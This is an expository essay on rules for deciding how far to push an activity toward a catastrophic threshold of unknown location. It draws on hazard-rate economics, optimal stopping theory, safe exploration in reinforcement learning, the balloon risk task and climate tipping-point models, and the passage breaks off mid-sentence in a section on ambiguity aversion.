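# Decision Rules for Approaching a Catastrophic Threshold of Unknown Location

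## The problem and its terms

Some activities bring greater benefits the further people take them, but cause irreversible harm past a point that nobody can locate in advance. Greenhouse-gas emissions may set off the melting of an ice sheet, and a growing outbreak may overwhelm a health system, but nobody knows at what level either would happen. Economists, earth-system scientists, statisticians and computer scientists have each proposed rules for deciding whether to go further. These rules are also relevant to deciding how far to increase the capability of artificial intelligence (AI).

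In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The skater enjoys going further out, but the ice thins with distance from the shore and at some point cracks. It may hold for a while after the first crack, long enough for the skater to turn back. When it breaks, the harm depends on how far the skater still is from shore.

The level, written Q, is how far the activity has gone. For the skater it is the distance from the shore, and in other settings it is the carbon dioxide emitted so far, the number of people infected or the capability of an AI model. Economists call it the stock. The threshold is the level beyond which a catastrophe is set in motion, and crossing means passing it, whether or not anyone notices at the time. The crossing and the catastrophe are separate events, as the crack and the break are for the skater, though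 they coincide in the simplest models.

The loss, D, is the value that the catastrophe destroys. Liski and Salanié compute it as the value of staying at the current level for ever minus the value of what remains after the catastrophe. For example, an activity that yields 10 a year for ever is worth 200 at a discount rate of 5 percent. If a catastrophe would leave something worth 40, the loss is 160. In their model, a catastrophe at a higher level causes an equal or greater loss.

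Crossing a threshold is irreversible if going back across it does not undo the effects. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a crossing as a permanent change in how the climate behaves. Later cooling does not restore melted ice sheets or recapture released methane on any timescale that matters for policy. Irreversibility is harmful mainly when combined with uncertainty. Tsur and Zemel (2012) explain in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* that a planner who could foresee an irreversible outcome could also avoid it.

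Since nobody knows where the threshold lies, the planner needs a prior, the probabilities assigned to its possible locations before advancing. Write F(Q) for the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below Q, and f(Q) for the corresponding density. The hazard rate is then

h(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q)).

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of distance, that the threshold lies in the next small step, given that it has not already been crossed. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, interprets the same formula as the chance that a mine runs out with the next bit of ore, given that the mine has lasted until now.

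### Updating after a safe step

If a crossing is immediately apparent, a planner who has reached level Q without a catastrophe knows that the threshold lies above Q. The planner therefore removes the part of the prior at or below Q and rescales the rest to sum to one. The probability that the threshold lies beyond some higher level q becomes (1 − F(q)) / (1 − F(Q)). Liski and Salanié describe this as truncation of the prior. The planner in *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (1978) already revises the odds on the size of a reserve in this way, by conditioning on how much society has used so far.

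For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Each unit gained safely adds a permanent benefit of 1. Crossing the threshold causes a loss of D, which is the same wherever the crossing happens and is subtracted from whatever the planner has gained. The probability density is 1/100 throughout the range, and the probability that the threshold lies beyond Q is (100 − Q)/100. Dividing the density by this probability gives a hazard rate of 1/(100 − Q).

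| Level safely reached | Chance that the next unit crosses | Chance, seen from 0, of getting this far | Average location of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 50 |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 75 |
| 80 | 5% | 20% | 90 |
| 90 | 10% | 10% | 95 |
| 99 | 100% | 1% | 99.5 |

Small risks add up. A planner who moves from 0 to 50 one unit at a time never takes a step with more than a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold, but has only a 50 percent chance of reaching 50 safely (99/100 × 98/99 × … × 50/51 = 50/100). If the planner does reach 50 safely, the threshold's expected location moves from 50 to 75, but the expected distance to it falls from 50 to 25.

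Lemoine and Traeger use the same kind of prior for global warming. In their base case, the temperature threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest warming so far and 4.27°C. Its average location as of 2005 is 2.5°C, which implies a starting point of about 0.73°C. By their formula, a further 0.1°C of warming from there had a 2.8 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If warming reached 3°C without crossing it, the next 0.1°C would have a chance of almost 8 percent. They add that probability placed on levels the planner would never reach anyway can represent the chance that there is no threshold. A planner in the 0-to-100 case who would stop at 80 for other reasons can treat the last 20 percent this way.

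The hazard rate rises because of the prior, not the updating. Under an exponential prior, which has no upper limit, the hazard rate stays constant however far one goes. Kumar thought a constant rate unrealistic for a mineral deposit, because a finite deposit has to run out. That argument is weaker for thresholds that may not exist.

Surviving changes the odds, but it does not by itself give the planner a reason to go past a stopping point chosen with the right prior and the right stakes. Tsur and Zemel point out that a plan made at the start already accounts for everything that safe steps will reveal, since the only news that can arrive while the activity continues is that nothing has happened yet. In the 0-to-100 case, the planner can work out at level 0 that the first unit past level 50 will carry a 2 percent risk if the earlier steps are safe.

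Not every movement of the level carries risk. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, study a resource whose reserves fluctuate by chance and collapse if they fall to an unknown point. The owner runs an immediate risk of tipping the system, and learns about where the tipping point is, only when reserves reach a new low. For an activity that grows towards its threshold, the relevant record is the highest level so far. If the level falls from 60 to 40, the planner can return it to 60 without any new risk, provided that the threshold is fixed and a crossing would have been noticed.

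### Where the rules come from

Economists ask how far it is worth going. Murray Kemp began this work in 1976 with the problem of eating a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for an exhaustible resource, and the eater learns its size only on reaching the end, which Kemp called "a moment of sorrow". Kemp showed that the best rate of eating need not fall steadily over time, as it does when the size is known. In *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, Kemp and Long (2007) concluded that not knowing how much there is calls for caution, and that the hazard rate at each moment determines how much. This approach leads to the marginal rule, which is to advance while the gain from a small further step exceeds the hazard rate times the loss.

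The other early paper, Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, also from 1976, defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. Her example of a temporary catastrophe was radioactive pollution from a power plant, and economists often cite her for nuclear accidents. Her example of an irreversible one was closer to Kemp's cake, with society accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute. Tsur and Zemel place her among the economists who model catastrophes as genuinely random events, whose probability may depend on the current state of the system but not on whether the activity has just reached a record level.

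Scientists who work with the idea of a safe operating space look for a safe boundary, a fixed limit set below the range in which they expect the threshold to lie. They do not weigh the consequences of each further step. The political limit of 2°C on global warming has this form, as do the "budgets" for total carbon dioxide emissions that governments often use to express climate targets. Liski and Salanié note, however, that the size of a safe budget is highly uncertain.

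Optimal stopping theory, a branch of probability and statistics, is about when to quit. In the basic problem in the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a person observes random quantities one at a time. After each one, the person may continue or stop and collect a reward that depends on the observations so far. The task is to find the stopping rule with the highest expected reward. In one exercise, a burglar keeps his takings until the police catch him, at which point he loses everything, including whatever he owned at the start. His chance of getting caught is the same at every burglary while the amount at stake grows, the reverse of the 0-to-100 case, where the hazard rate grows and the loss is constant. Another standard problem in the textbook is to sound an alarm soon after a stream of measurements changes its behaviour, when both false alarms and delays carry a penalty.

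In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and some errors wreck the machine it controls. Researchers on safe exploration therefore ask which steps they can show to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) starts from how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The novice lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut. The paper defines exploration as safe at level δ (delta) if, whenever someone calls a halt, the machine can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of points known to be safe and works cautiously outwards. The paper tests it on a rover exploring an unfamiliar map.

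### Questions that separate the cases

No single rule fits every threshold. In *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2021) classified economic models of environmental catastrophes by what triggers the event, how the system behaves afterwards and what form the damage takes, and found that the best response depends strongly on each of these features. The answers to five questions largely determine which rule suits someone deciding on the next step.

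- Does a crossing show at once? Truncation works only if it does. The Greenland ice sheet may have passed its critical temperature in the 1970s or may not reach it for years, and the ice responds too slowly for anyone to tell. The planner then has to reckon with a legacy, the probability that a past step has already crossed the threshold although no catastrophe has yet occurred. How fast the level rose matters too: according to *Acting in the Darkness*, an economic analysis of undetected tipping points, survival says almost nothing about the threshold if most of the rise is recent.

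- Can one retreat? Infections can fall again, while nobody can put burnt oil back in the ground. Even where the level can come down, retreat may or may not help after a crossing. It helps the skater, who is closer to the shore when the ice breaks. It does not restore the old climate in Lemoine and Traeger's model. A way back must also be one that the planner can find. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a learner with two equally likely maps, each of which contains a route home, but not the same route. Setting out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists.

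- Does the threshold move? Tsur and Zemel separate ignorance about a fixed threshold from triggers that are random in themselves, such as a disease that breaks out only when pollution and bad weather coincide. With a fixed threshold and immediate detection, standing still is safe. With a random trigger it is not, and a level that did no harm last year may do harm this year.

- Can the safety margin be measured? In Kemp's problem and in the 0-to-100 case the only way to learn whether level 51 is safe is to go there. A skater who can drill a hole and measure the ice ahead is much better off. Methods of safe exploration rely on something like the drill: Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that a learner can find out about a situation before entering it, which requires that measurements in one place carry information about another.

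- Is anyone else advancing? Liski and Salanié mention two models in which several parties face a common threshold. In one, by Chen (2020), the firm that goes too far bears the cost alone. In the other, by Diekert (2017), everyone pays for a crossing, whoever causes it. Where all parties push up the same level, as countries do with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, one party that stops still faces the hazard that the others create.

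## Deciding when to stop if a crossing shows at once

In the simplest case, there is one decision-maker, the threshold is fixed, and a crossing is obvious at once. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, study a coastal aquifer that seawater may enter if pumping lowers the fresh water too far. Any further drop may reach the critical water level if the manager does not know where it is, so the manager has to weigh the expected damage against the value of the water. If the level were known, the manager would stay above it, whatever the size of the damage.

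### The marginal rule

Consider a planner at level Q who thinks of going further by a small amount x. If g is the gain per unit of advance, the step brings gx when nothing goes wrong. The chance that the threshold lies within the step is about h(Q)x, the hazard rate times the length of the step, and a crossing costs D. Compared with stopping at Q, the step is worth on average

gx − h(Q)Dx.

A crossing may also cost the planner part of the step's own gain, but that correction is proportional to x² and becomes negligible as the step shrinks. Dividing by x leaves g − h(Q)D. The planner advances while this is positive and stops where

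g = h(Q)D.

Liski and Salanié derive the same condition for a planner who discounts the future. Their g is the immediate benefit of a little more activity plus the discounted value of living with a permanently higher level. For a pollutant, that lasting effect is a harm and reduces g. They assume that g falls as the level rises, while the loss and the hazard rate never fall, so the difference g − h(Q)D falls as the level rises and equals zero at one level at most.

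D compares a crossing with staying at Q forever, so it leaves out any gains the planner still expected beyond Q. This does not distort the stopping level, because at that level the planner expects no further gains.

In the 0-to-100 case, g is 1 and the hazard rate is 1/(100 − Q). The planner stops where 1 = D/(100 − Q), at level 100 − D. If D is 40, the stopping level is 60. Averaging the outcomes confirms this. A planner who aims for 60 has a 40 percent chance of getting there and gaining 60. Otherwise the crossing comes at 30 on average, for a net result of 30 − 40 = −10. The overall average is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 10 = 18. Aiming for 50 or 70 gives an average of 17.5.

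| Loss D | Stopping level | Chance of crossing on the way | Hazard rate at the stopping level | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 5% per unit | 32 |
| 40 | 60 | 60% | 2.5% per unit | 18 |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.25% per unit | 2 |
| 95 | 5 | 5% | 1.05% per unit | 0.125 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

A 60 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable here only because a loss of 40 is modest next to the 100 units the activity might yield. With a loss of 95, the planner takes five steps and gains almost nothing on average. With a loss above 100, even the first unit, at a risk of 1 percent, has an expected loss greater than its gain. Most events that people call catastrophes belong in the bottom row.

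The decision also depends on what the catastrophe destroys. In Tsur and Zemel's model, if an intrusion would end all use of the aquifer, the manager should always draw down a full aquifer at least a little, because an aquifer that nobody pumps yields nothing and so there is nothing to lose at the start. If the manager could repair the intrusion, but only at a very high price, it may be best to avoid any drawdown. The manager would owe the repair bill however little water the aquifer had supplied. The bill is a loss from outside the activity, like the fixed D in the 0-to-100 case.

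### When looking one step ahead is enough

The marginal rule is based only on the next small step. It corresponds to the one-step look-ahead rule, or myopic rule, in optimal stopping theory. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, defines this as the rule of stopping at the first stage where the return from stopping at once is at least as great as the expected return from taking exactly one more step and then stopping.

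This comparison is right when it favours going on, because at least one plan that continues does better than stopping, but it can be wrong when it favours stopping. The chapter gives the example of someone who can collect 1 by stopping now, 0 by stopping after one step, 2 by stopping after two steps and nothing after that. Looking only one step ahead, this person stops with 1 and misses the 2. An activity whose early stages cost more than they bring in has the same pattern.

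In 1961 the mathematicians Chow and Robbins found a condition that rules out such mistakes. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. In a monotone problem with a last stage, the one-step rule is optimal. The proof works backwards from the second-to-last stage, where only one step remains and looking one step ahead therefore covers every option. If stopping is best there, then a planner who continues at the stage before it will take one step and stop, which is the option the rule considered. The same argument applies to each earlier stage, back to the present.

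The one-step rule can fail even in a monotone problem if there is no last stage. One counterexample in the chapter amounts to a debt that a coin toss either cancels or doubles. Each single toss is slightly worse than paying the debt, so the rule ends the game immediately. Yet a debtor who keeps tossing is certain to be free of the debt eventually. The chapter excludes such cases by also requiring that the problem with a distant enough deadline be worth nearly as much as the problem with no deadline.

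The 0-to-100 case meets all the theorem's conditions. There are at most 100 units to go, the gain and the loss are constant, and the hazard rate only rises. A planner who should stop at 60 should also stop at 61, so no plan that continues past 60 is better.

The one-step rule can also stop a planner too early when each step yields measurements of the distance to the threshold. The chapter describes a statistician who pays for each observation used to estimate an average. With certain costs, a plan limited to one or two observations is not worth the cost, but it is worth taking one observation with the option of taking forty more if the first result justifies them. A planner who advances towards an unknown threshold has no such option as long as the only possible news is that nothing has happened yet.

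### Pumping a balloon

In a balloon game, the loss from crossing the threshold grows with the level. Each safe pump adds 1 to the player's winnings, but the player loses all the winnings if the balloon bursts, which is equally likely to happen at any pump from 1 to 100. After k safe pumps, the next one has a 1/(100 − k) chance of bursting the balloon and losing k, and a (99 − k)/(100 − k) chance of adding 1. Another pump raises the expected winnings as long as 99 − k is greater than k, so the player should stop after the fiftieth pump. The balloon survives fifty pumps half the time, so the average winnings are 25.

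Psychologists use this game, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, to measure people's appetite for risk. Lejuez and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020) describes the original design. Each participant pumped up 90 balloons on a computer screen, 30 in each of three colours, for 5 cents a pump. Orange balloons burst within 8 pumps, yellow ones within 32 and blue ones within 128, and the average bursting points were 4, 16 and 64. The experimenters did not tell participants these limits or averages.

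For the blue balloons, the best plan is to stop after 64 pumps. Younger adults typically make about half as many, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*, which cites the 2002 experiment. A player who always stops at 32 keeps the money three times out of four and earns $1.20 per balloon on average, only a quarter less than the $1.60 from the best plan.

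Part of players' apparent caution comes from how researchers count pumps. When a balloon bursts, researchers don't learn how many pumps the player intended. Someone who always aims for 64 pumps will lose half the balloons, after 32 or 33 pumps on average, so their recorded average will be only about 48. Lejuez and colleagues therefore proposed counting only the balloons that did not burst. De Groot objects that this average is still too low, because the attempts with the highest targets are the most likely to burst and be excluded. A later version of the task avoids the problem by asking players to state their number of pumps in advance.

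Ignorance of the odds may explain some of the rest. De Groot reports that players do better on later balloons, which suggests that they learn the odds as they go. Some later experiments changed what players were told or how many pumps a balloon could take. In *The moderating role of legal emotions*, the experimenters told players that a balloon could burst after any number of pumps from 1 to 128. *Effects of Age and Initial Risk Perception on Balloon Analog Risk Task* used balloons that burst within 30 pumps, for which the best stopping point is about 15.

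In the 2002 experiment, people who pumped more also scored higher on impulsivity and sensation seeking, and reported more risky behaviour in daily life. High scores are not a sign of bad judgement, because up to 64 pumps, taking more risk also raises average earnings. De Groot counts this mixing of risk with expected value among the task's main faults. The task is also a poor guide to how people handle a catastrophe that can happen only once, because a player whose balloon bursts loses only that balloon's winnings and can correct the mistake on the next one. De Groot does mention that players who have seen too few bursts may take more risk, which might also apply to a one-time catastrophe.

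### The shape of the hazard

When the gain and the loss are constant, the best stopping point depends on how the hazard rate changes with the level. If the rate rises, as in the 0-to-100 case, the planner stops partway. If it is constant, the planner has no reason to stop partway. For example, at a hazard rate of 1 percent per unit and a gain of 1 per unit, the planner should never start if the loss is 110, but should advance for ever if the loss is 90, even though this makes a crossing certain in the end.

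A constant hazard can still lead to a stopping point if the amount at risk grows. *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a burglar who loses his whole fortune if the police catch him. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent each time and the average haul is 1, another burglary raises his expected fortune only while 0.9 × (fortune + 1) exceeds his current fortune. He should stop once his fortune, including anything he owned before he started, reaches 9.

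A falling hazard rate breaks the monotone condition, so the marginal rule can lead to a bad decision. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the first 10 units and an 80 percent chance that there is none. The activity can run to 100, each unit adds 1, and a crossing causes a loss of 60. The hazard rate starts at 2 percent per unit, so the first unit adds 1 but carries an expected loss of 1.2. A planner who follows the marginal rule therefore stays at 0. But a planner who goes all the way has an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise ends up, on average, with 5 − 60 = −55, which gives an expected result of 69. Going all the way is better on average than staying at 0 as long as the loss from a crossing is below 405.

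In such a case the planner has to compare the total risk and gain of each path. The worst choice is to stop halfway through the dangerous range, after taking much of the risk for little of the gain. A planner who has already passed through that range should continue. This advice depends on the belief that the danger lies early, which a planner who is unsure of the prior cannot rely on. Economic models usually exclude this problem by assumption. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises. Décamps and colleagues make the equivalent assumption for a shrinking resource and call it standard in models of tipping points. The single stopping level in these models follows partly from that assumption.

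### Why the resting points form an interval

The marginal rule gives the level at which an advancing planner should stop. It does not cover a planner who has inherited a higher level that was reached without a crossing. Tsur and Zemel answer that staying put is best anywhere within an interval of levels. A planner below the interval should advance to its lower edge, and a planner above it should retreat to its upper edge.

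The lower edge is the stopping level of the marginal rule. The upper edge is the level the planner would choose if no catastrophe were possible. In the aquifer, it is the depth at which the extra cost of pumping from a lower water table equals the value of the extra water.

In the 0-to-100 case, suppose the gain from another unit falls steadily from 1 at level 0 to zero at level 70, after which more activity does net harm. The loss is again 40. The marginal rule then requires 1 − Q/70 = 40/(100 − Q), which holds at level 30, where both sides equal 4/7. The interval therefore runs from 30 to 70. A planner at 10 should advance to 30, a planner at 50 should stay there, and a planner at 85 should come back to 70. The planner at 85 retreats because activity beyond 70 does net harm, not because of the threshold, since having reached 85 already shows that every lower level is safe.

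At 50, going further would gain 2/7 per unit against an expected loss of 4/5, and going back would give up benefits without adding any safety. Tsur and Zemel prove the result by splitting the problem in two. A planner who only retreats faces no danger and can ignore the threshold, while one who only advances must count the expected loss at every step. Inside the interval, advancing is better if the threshold is ignored, and retreating is better if it is included. But ignoring the threshold is valid only for retreating, and including it is valid only for advancing, so neither move is justified and the planner stays put.

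Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found an interval of this kind for atmospheric pollution with an unknown trigger level, and Liski and Salanié later proved the result under weaker assumptions. As a result, two planners with the same prior, gains and loss may rightly stay at different levels, one at 30 and the other at 50, only because the second started higher. Moving from 30 to 50 may still have been a mistake at the time. Where several users share a resource, as in Diekert's model, one user's decision to stay at the current level keeps it safe only if the others stay there too.

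A larger expected loss from a crossing at the next step widens the interval by moving its lower edge down, while the upper edge stays where it was. In the aquifer model, a planner who starts outside the interval approaches the edge ever more slowly and never reaches it. If the threshold lies beyond the edge, the planner never learns for certain that the plan was safe.

If the trigger is random, the interval disappears because holding the level steady is no longer safe. Tsur and Zemel find a single best resting level in that case, which depends more on how the hazard varies with the level than on how high the hazard is. If pumping does not affect the chance of an intrusion and each intrusion costs a fixed sum, the threat does not change the best water level, however large the sum. But if an intrusion would end all use of the aquifer, the manager should pump more than without the threat, to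 extract the water while it is still fresh.

### Large steps and small steps

If the threshold is fixed, taking small steps does not by itself make a crossing less likely, though people often recommend it as a precaution. In the 0-to-100 case, a planner who goes from 0 to 60 crosses if the threshold lies below 60. The chance of that is 60 percent, whether the planner takes one step or sixty. Going slowly also delays the benefits.

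Small steps do help if the damage depends on how far the planner overshoots. Suppose each unit beyond the threshold adds 1 to the loss of 40, and gains made beyond it count for nothing. If a single leap to 60 crosses the threshold, it overshoots by 30 units on average. This adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the expected loss, which cancels the average gain of 18. With steps of 10, the average overshoot is 5 units and the extra expected loss is 3. Very small steps reduce the extra loss almost to zero, provided the planner notices the crossing and stops at once.

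Delay can also be useful if safety improves in the meantime. If better preparation cuts the loss from 40 to 20, the stopping level rises from 60 to 80 and a crossing on the way does half as much damage. A planner who expects such an improvement soon has a reason to wait even where the marginal rule already permits an advance. Waiting brings this benefit only if someone uses the time to make the activity safer, and dividing the same advance into more steps over the same period does not help.

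Information is a reason for taking steps only if the planner can still use it. In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, a crossing reveals the critical level too late to change the policy. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) study a case where the manager can reverse the damage from a crossing, at some cost, and try again. The pollutant does harm through the amount released in each period, and the threshold is fixed but unknown. If releasing 40 units was safe and 60 was not, the threshold must lie between them, and the manager can use that knowledge in every later period.

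Groeneveld and colleagues measure experimentation as the difference between the best pollution level when the manager can learn from it and the best level without learning. Experimentation shrinks as the discount rate rises, because the benefits of knowledge come only later. It does not consistently rise or fall as repairs become more expensive. A plausible reason is that cheap repairs make the threshold's location hardly worth knowing, while expensive ones make it too costly to find out. In their calculations with more than two decisions, a manager following the best plan may cross the same threshold several times before settling down. When repairs are expensive, a manager with endless decisions ahead should stop experimenting at the same point as one with only two. These results do not justify experimenting with a threshold that people can cross only once.

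### When the level also moves by chance

In the models so far, the planner controls the level exactly. In the model of Décamps and colleagues, the reserves also fluctuate randomly, and the owner decides when to extract. Once the reserves cross the tipping point, the owner continues with a less productive resource. The best policy depends on the current reserves and the lowest level they have reached.

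If reserves were not too high from the start, the owner should let them grow to a ceiling and extract only the excess. The ceiling lies above the record low, which leaves a buffer, so reserves reach a new low only after a run of bad shocks. In the models without shocks, by contrast, the planner sets every new record on purpose and can stay at the most extreme level that has proved safe.

The ceiling is lower if reserves have survived a lower level in the past. An owner whose reserves survive an accidental low therefore acts differently afterwards, although a complete plan would have provided for this in advance. The owner also keeps a smaller buffer than someone who knew that the system would tip at the lowest level survived so far, because the true tipping point is probably lower.

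If reserves start out very high, the owner wants to reduce them quickly, and the best way to do so depends on how much harm overshooting the tipping point would do. In some cases the owner would reduce reserves just as far after a tip as before it, so one large extraction does no extra harm. In others, a tip makes the remaining reserves worth more in the ground than out of it, so the owner would regret a large extraction that went past the tipping point. Décamps and colleagues show that no policy is exactly optimal in these cases. The owner should extract very fast but continuously, to be able to stop the moment the system tips, and for any rate of extraction a faster one may come closer to the ideal. Speed does no harm in this model because the owner immediately sees the tip and can stop at once. A delay between the crossing and its visible effects would remove that protection.

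## Choosing the odds and the stakes

The marginal rule requires two numbers, the hazard rate and the loss, and both must be estimated. Climate economists have done the most detailed work on these estimates.

### A planner who learns from each safe year

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. Each year, a planner for the whole world divides output among consumption, cutting emissions and investing in capital. Emissions accumulate in the atmosphere and warm the planet, and warming reduces output. The planner looks for the path with the highest total welfare, giving later years less weight.

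The prior is flat up to 4.27°C, and the planner truncates it after each safe year. If warming rises from T to T′ during a year, the chance of crossing the threshold is (T′ − T)/(4.27 − T), so the planner faces no risk and learns nothing in a year without further warming.

Lemoine and Traeger model two kinds of tipping, one at a time, and the planner knows the effect of each in advance. In the first, feedbacks strengthen, so doubling carbon dioxide causes 4, 5 or 6°C of warming instead of 3°C. In the second, oceans, soils and forests remove 25, 50 or 75 percent less carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

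They calculate the size of the loss instead of choosing it directly. They first work out the best policy for a world that has already tipped. The loss is the difference in value between that world and an untipped one with the same temperature, carbon and capital, so it depends on when the crossing happens. Stronger feedbacks do more harm if they come late, when there is already so much carbon dioxide in the air that even drastic cuts cannot prevent much of the extra warming. Weaker absorption of carbon dioxide is very harmful even if it comes early.

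Expecting help after crossing the threshold can make a planner less careful. One example is a heavily indebted country whose next loan might destroy investors' confidence. If the country expects its creditors to write off part of the debt in a crisis, as Eurozone leaders arranged for Greece in 2011, it has less to lose by borrowing more.

Without the risk of tipping, the best carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, and warming peaks at 3.3°C in 2187. The risk of the strongest feedback raises the tax to $13.50 and lowers the peak to 2.8°C, the largest reduction in the base case. The risk of the strongest loss of absorption raises the tax slightly more, to $14, but lowers the peak only to 3.0°C. All three peaks assume that tipping never occurs.

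The planner's prior runs from about 0.73°C to 4.27°C, so the chance that the threshold lies below a peak of 2.8°C is (2.8 − 0.73)/(4.27 − 0.73), or 58 percent. For a peak of 3.3°C, it is 73 percent. As in the 0-to-100 case with a loss of 40, the planner accepts a likely crossing because the modelled loss is modest compared with the cost of avoiding it.

### A random trigger and higher carbon prices

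Cai and Lontzek (2019), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, also start from DICE but make the trigger for tipping random. The social cost of carbon is the value of all the future damage from one more ton of emissions, and the best carbon tax normally equals it. An earlier version, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), gives the numbers. Above a certain temperature, each further degree adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of tipping. If warming stops two degrees above that temperature, the risk remains about 0.7 percent a year, or 50 percent over a century. Tipping takes an average of 50 years to complete and eventually destroys an average of 5 percent of output.

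In their main case, this risk raises the social cost of carbon in 2005 from $26 to $51 per ton of carbon dioxide, and warming peaks at around 2°C. If economic growth is also uncertain, the tipping risk raises the cost from $17 to $34. Across all the assumptions they tried with both risks, the cost ranges from $12 to $130.

Part of the difference from Lemoine and Traeger comes from an assumption about how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Without any tipping, the figure is $10 if people are as reluctant as Nordhaus assumed in 2007, and $26 with the greater willingness that Cai and colleagues prefer. This assumption changes the result more than the tipping risk does.

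Cai and colleagues criticise Lemoine and Traeger for assuming that tipping cannot occur while the temperature is below its previous record, since heat already in the system may still trigger it. They also object to the assumption that the full effect of tipping arrives at once and is known beforehand. However, the planner in Cai and colleagues' own model takes the link between warming and risk as given, so it cannot learn from a long run of safe years that the danger is smaller than expected.

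The models also differ on the best policy after a tip. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), Cai explains that the carbon price drops at once, because there is no longer a tip to prevent. Lemoine and Traeger's planner cuts emissions sharply in response to stronger feedbacks, because each ton now does more harm.

Several tipping points together can matter much more than one. Cai describes a 2016 model in which five tipping points affect one another's odds and raise the initial carbon price nearly eightfold. Combining the published models of individual tipping points gives a far lower estimate, an increase of about 25 percent, with a 10 percent chance of more than a doubling. Recent estimates of the total social cost of carbon include $336 and more than $1,200 per ton.

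### Where the prior comes from

Lemoine and Traeger picked 4.27°C because it puts the average threshold at 2.5°C, which they considered consistent with the political limit of 2°C. A prior chosen this way is weak support for that limit, and Lemoine and Traeger call such distributions guesstimates. Cai and colleagues relied on surveys of climate scientists, which is better, but the experts may have little evidence to base their answers on.

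The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that helps keep Europe mild, is a good example. In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether it could collapse. According to *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that global warming will weaken the AMOC, and that some 20 years of direct measurements are too few to isolate a weakening caused by people. They disagreed about whether it had weakened since about 1850.

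There may not be a single threshold temperature to estimate. The simulations in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different rates. When carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C of warming. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5°C. If the real ocean behaves this way, a prior over temperature alone leaves out the rate of increase, and raising carbon dioxide more slowly makes a crossing less likely, which it cannot do if the threshold is fixed.

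### Same average, different shape

Even a planner who knows the average location of the threshold may not know enough. The flat prior of the 0-to-100 case has an average of 50, and so does a peaked prior whose density rises linearly from zero at level 0 to its highest point at 50, then falls linearly to zero at 100. The peaked prior's hazard rate is 2Q/(5000 − Q²) up to level 50 and 2/(100 − Q) after that. Each unit still adds 1.

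| Loss D | Stopping level, flat prior | Chance of crossing | Stopping level, peaked prior | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 60 | 68% |
| 40 | 60 | 60% | 41 | 34% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 27 | 14% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 12 | 3% |

Which prior makes the planner more cautious depends on the size of the loss. The peaked prior does so when the loss is small, because the planner then reaches the middle of the range, where that prior concentrates the danger. When the loss is large, the planner stays near the start, where the peaked prior puts very little danger, so the other prior leads to more caution.

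The mistake is most serious when the loss is large. With a loss of 200, a planner who trusts the peaked prior advances to 12 and expects to gain about 6. If the flat prior is correct, the same plan loses about 13 on average. The decision depends on whether the first few units each carry a 1 percent risk or almost none, which can't be determined from an estimate of the average threshold.

An exponential prior with the same average has a constant hazard rate of 2 percent, so the planner continues indefinitely if the loss is 40 but never starts if it is 60.

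When Lemoine and Traeger widened their prior, so that the planner knew less about the threshold, the best policy became less careful. As the prior's upper limit rose towards 9°C, the policy approached the one for a world without tipping. When they lowered the limit to 3°C, the 2015 tax rose to as much as $16.50, and peak warming fell to just above 2.5°C. A wider prior spreads the same total probability over more degrees, so less of it falls on the next degree of warming. Changing the limit also moved the average threshold, so this test does not isolate the effect of spread as the table does.

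### Disliking unknown odds

Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix, even if they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the unknown urn. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds, which goes beyond a dislike of risk, ambiguity aversion. It could be a reason to stay away from a threshold that nobody understands.

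Lemoine and Traeger include it by changing how the planner averages the two possible futures. If V₀ is the value of the future without a tip, V₁ its value after one and h the chance of tipping, an ordinary planner computes (1 − h)V₀ + hV₁. An ambiguity-averse planner computes

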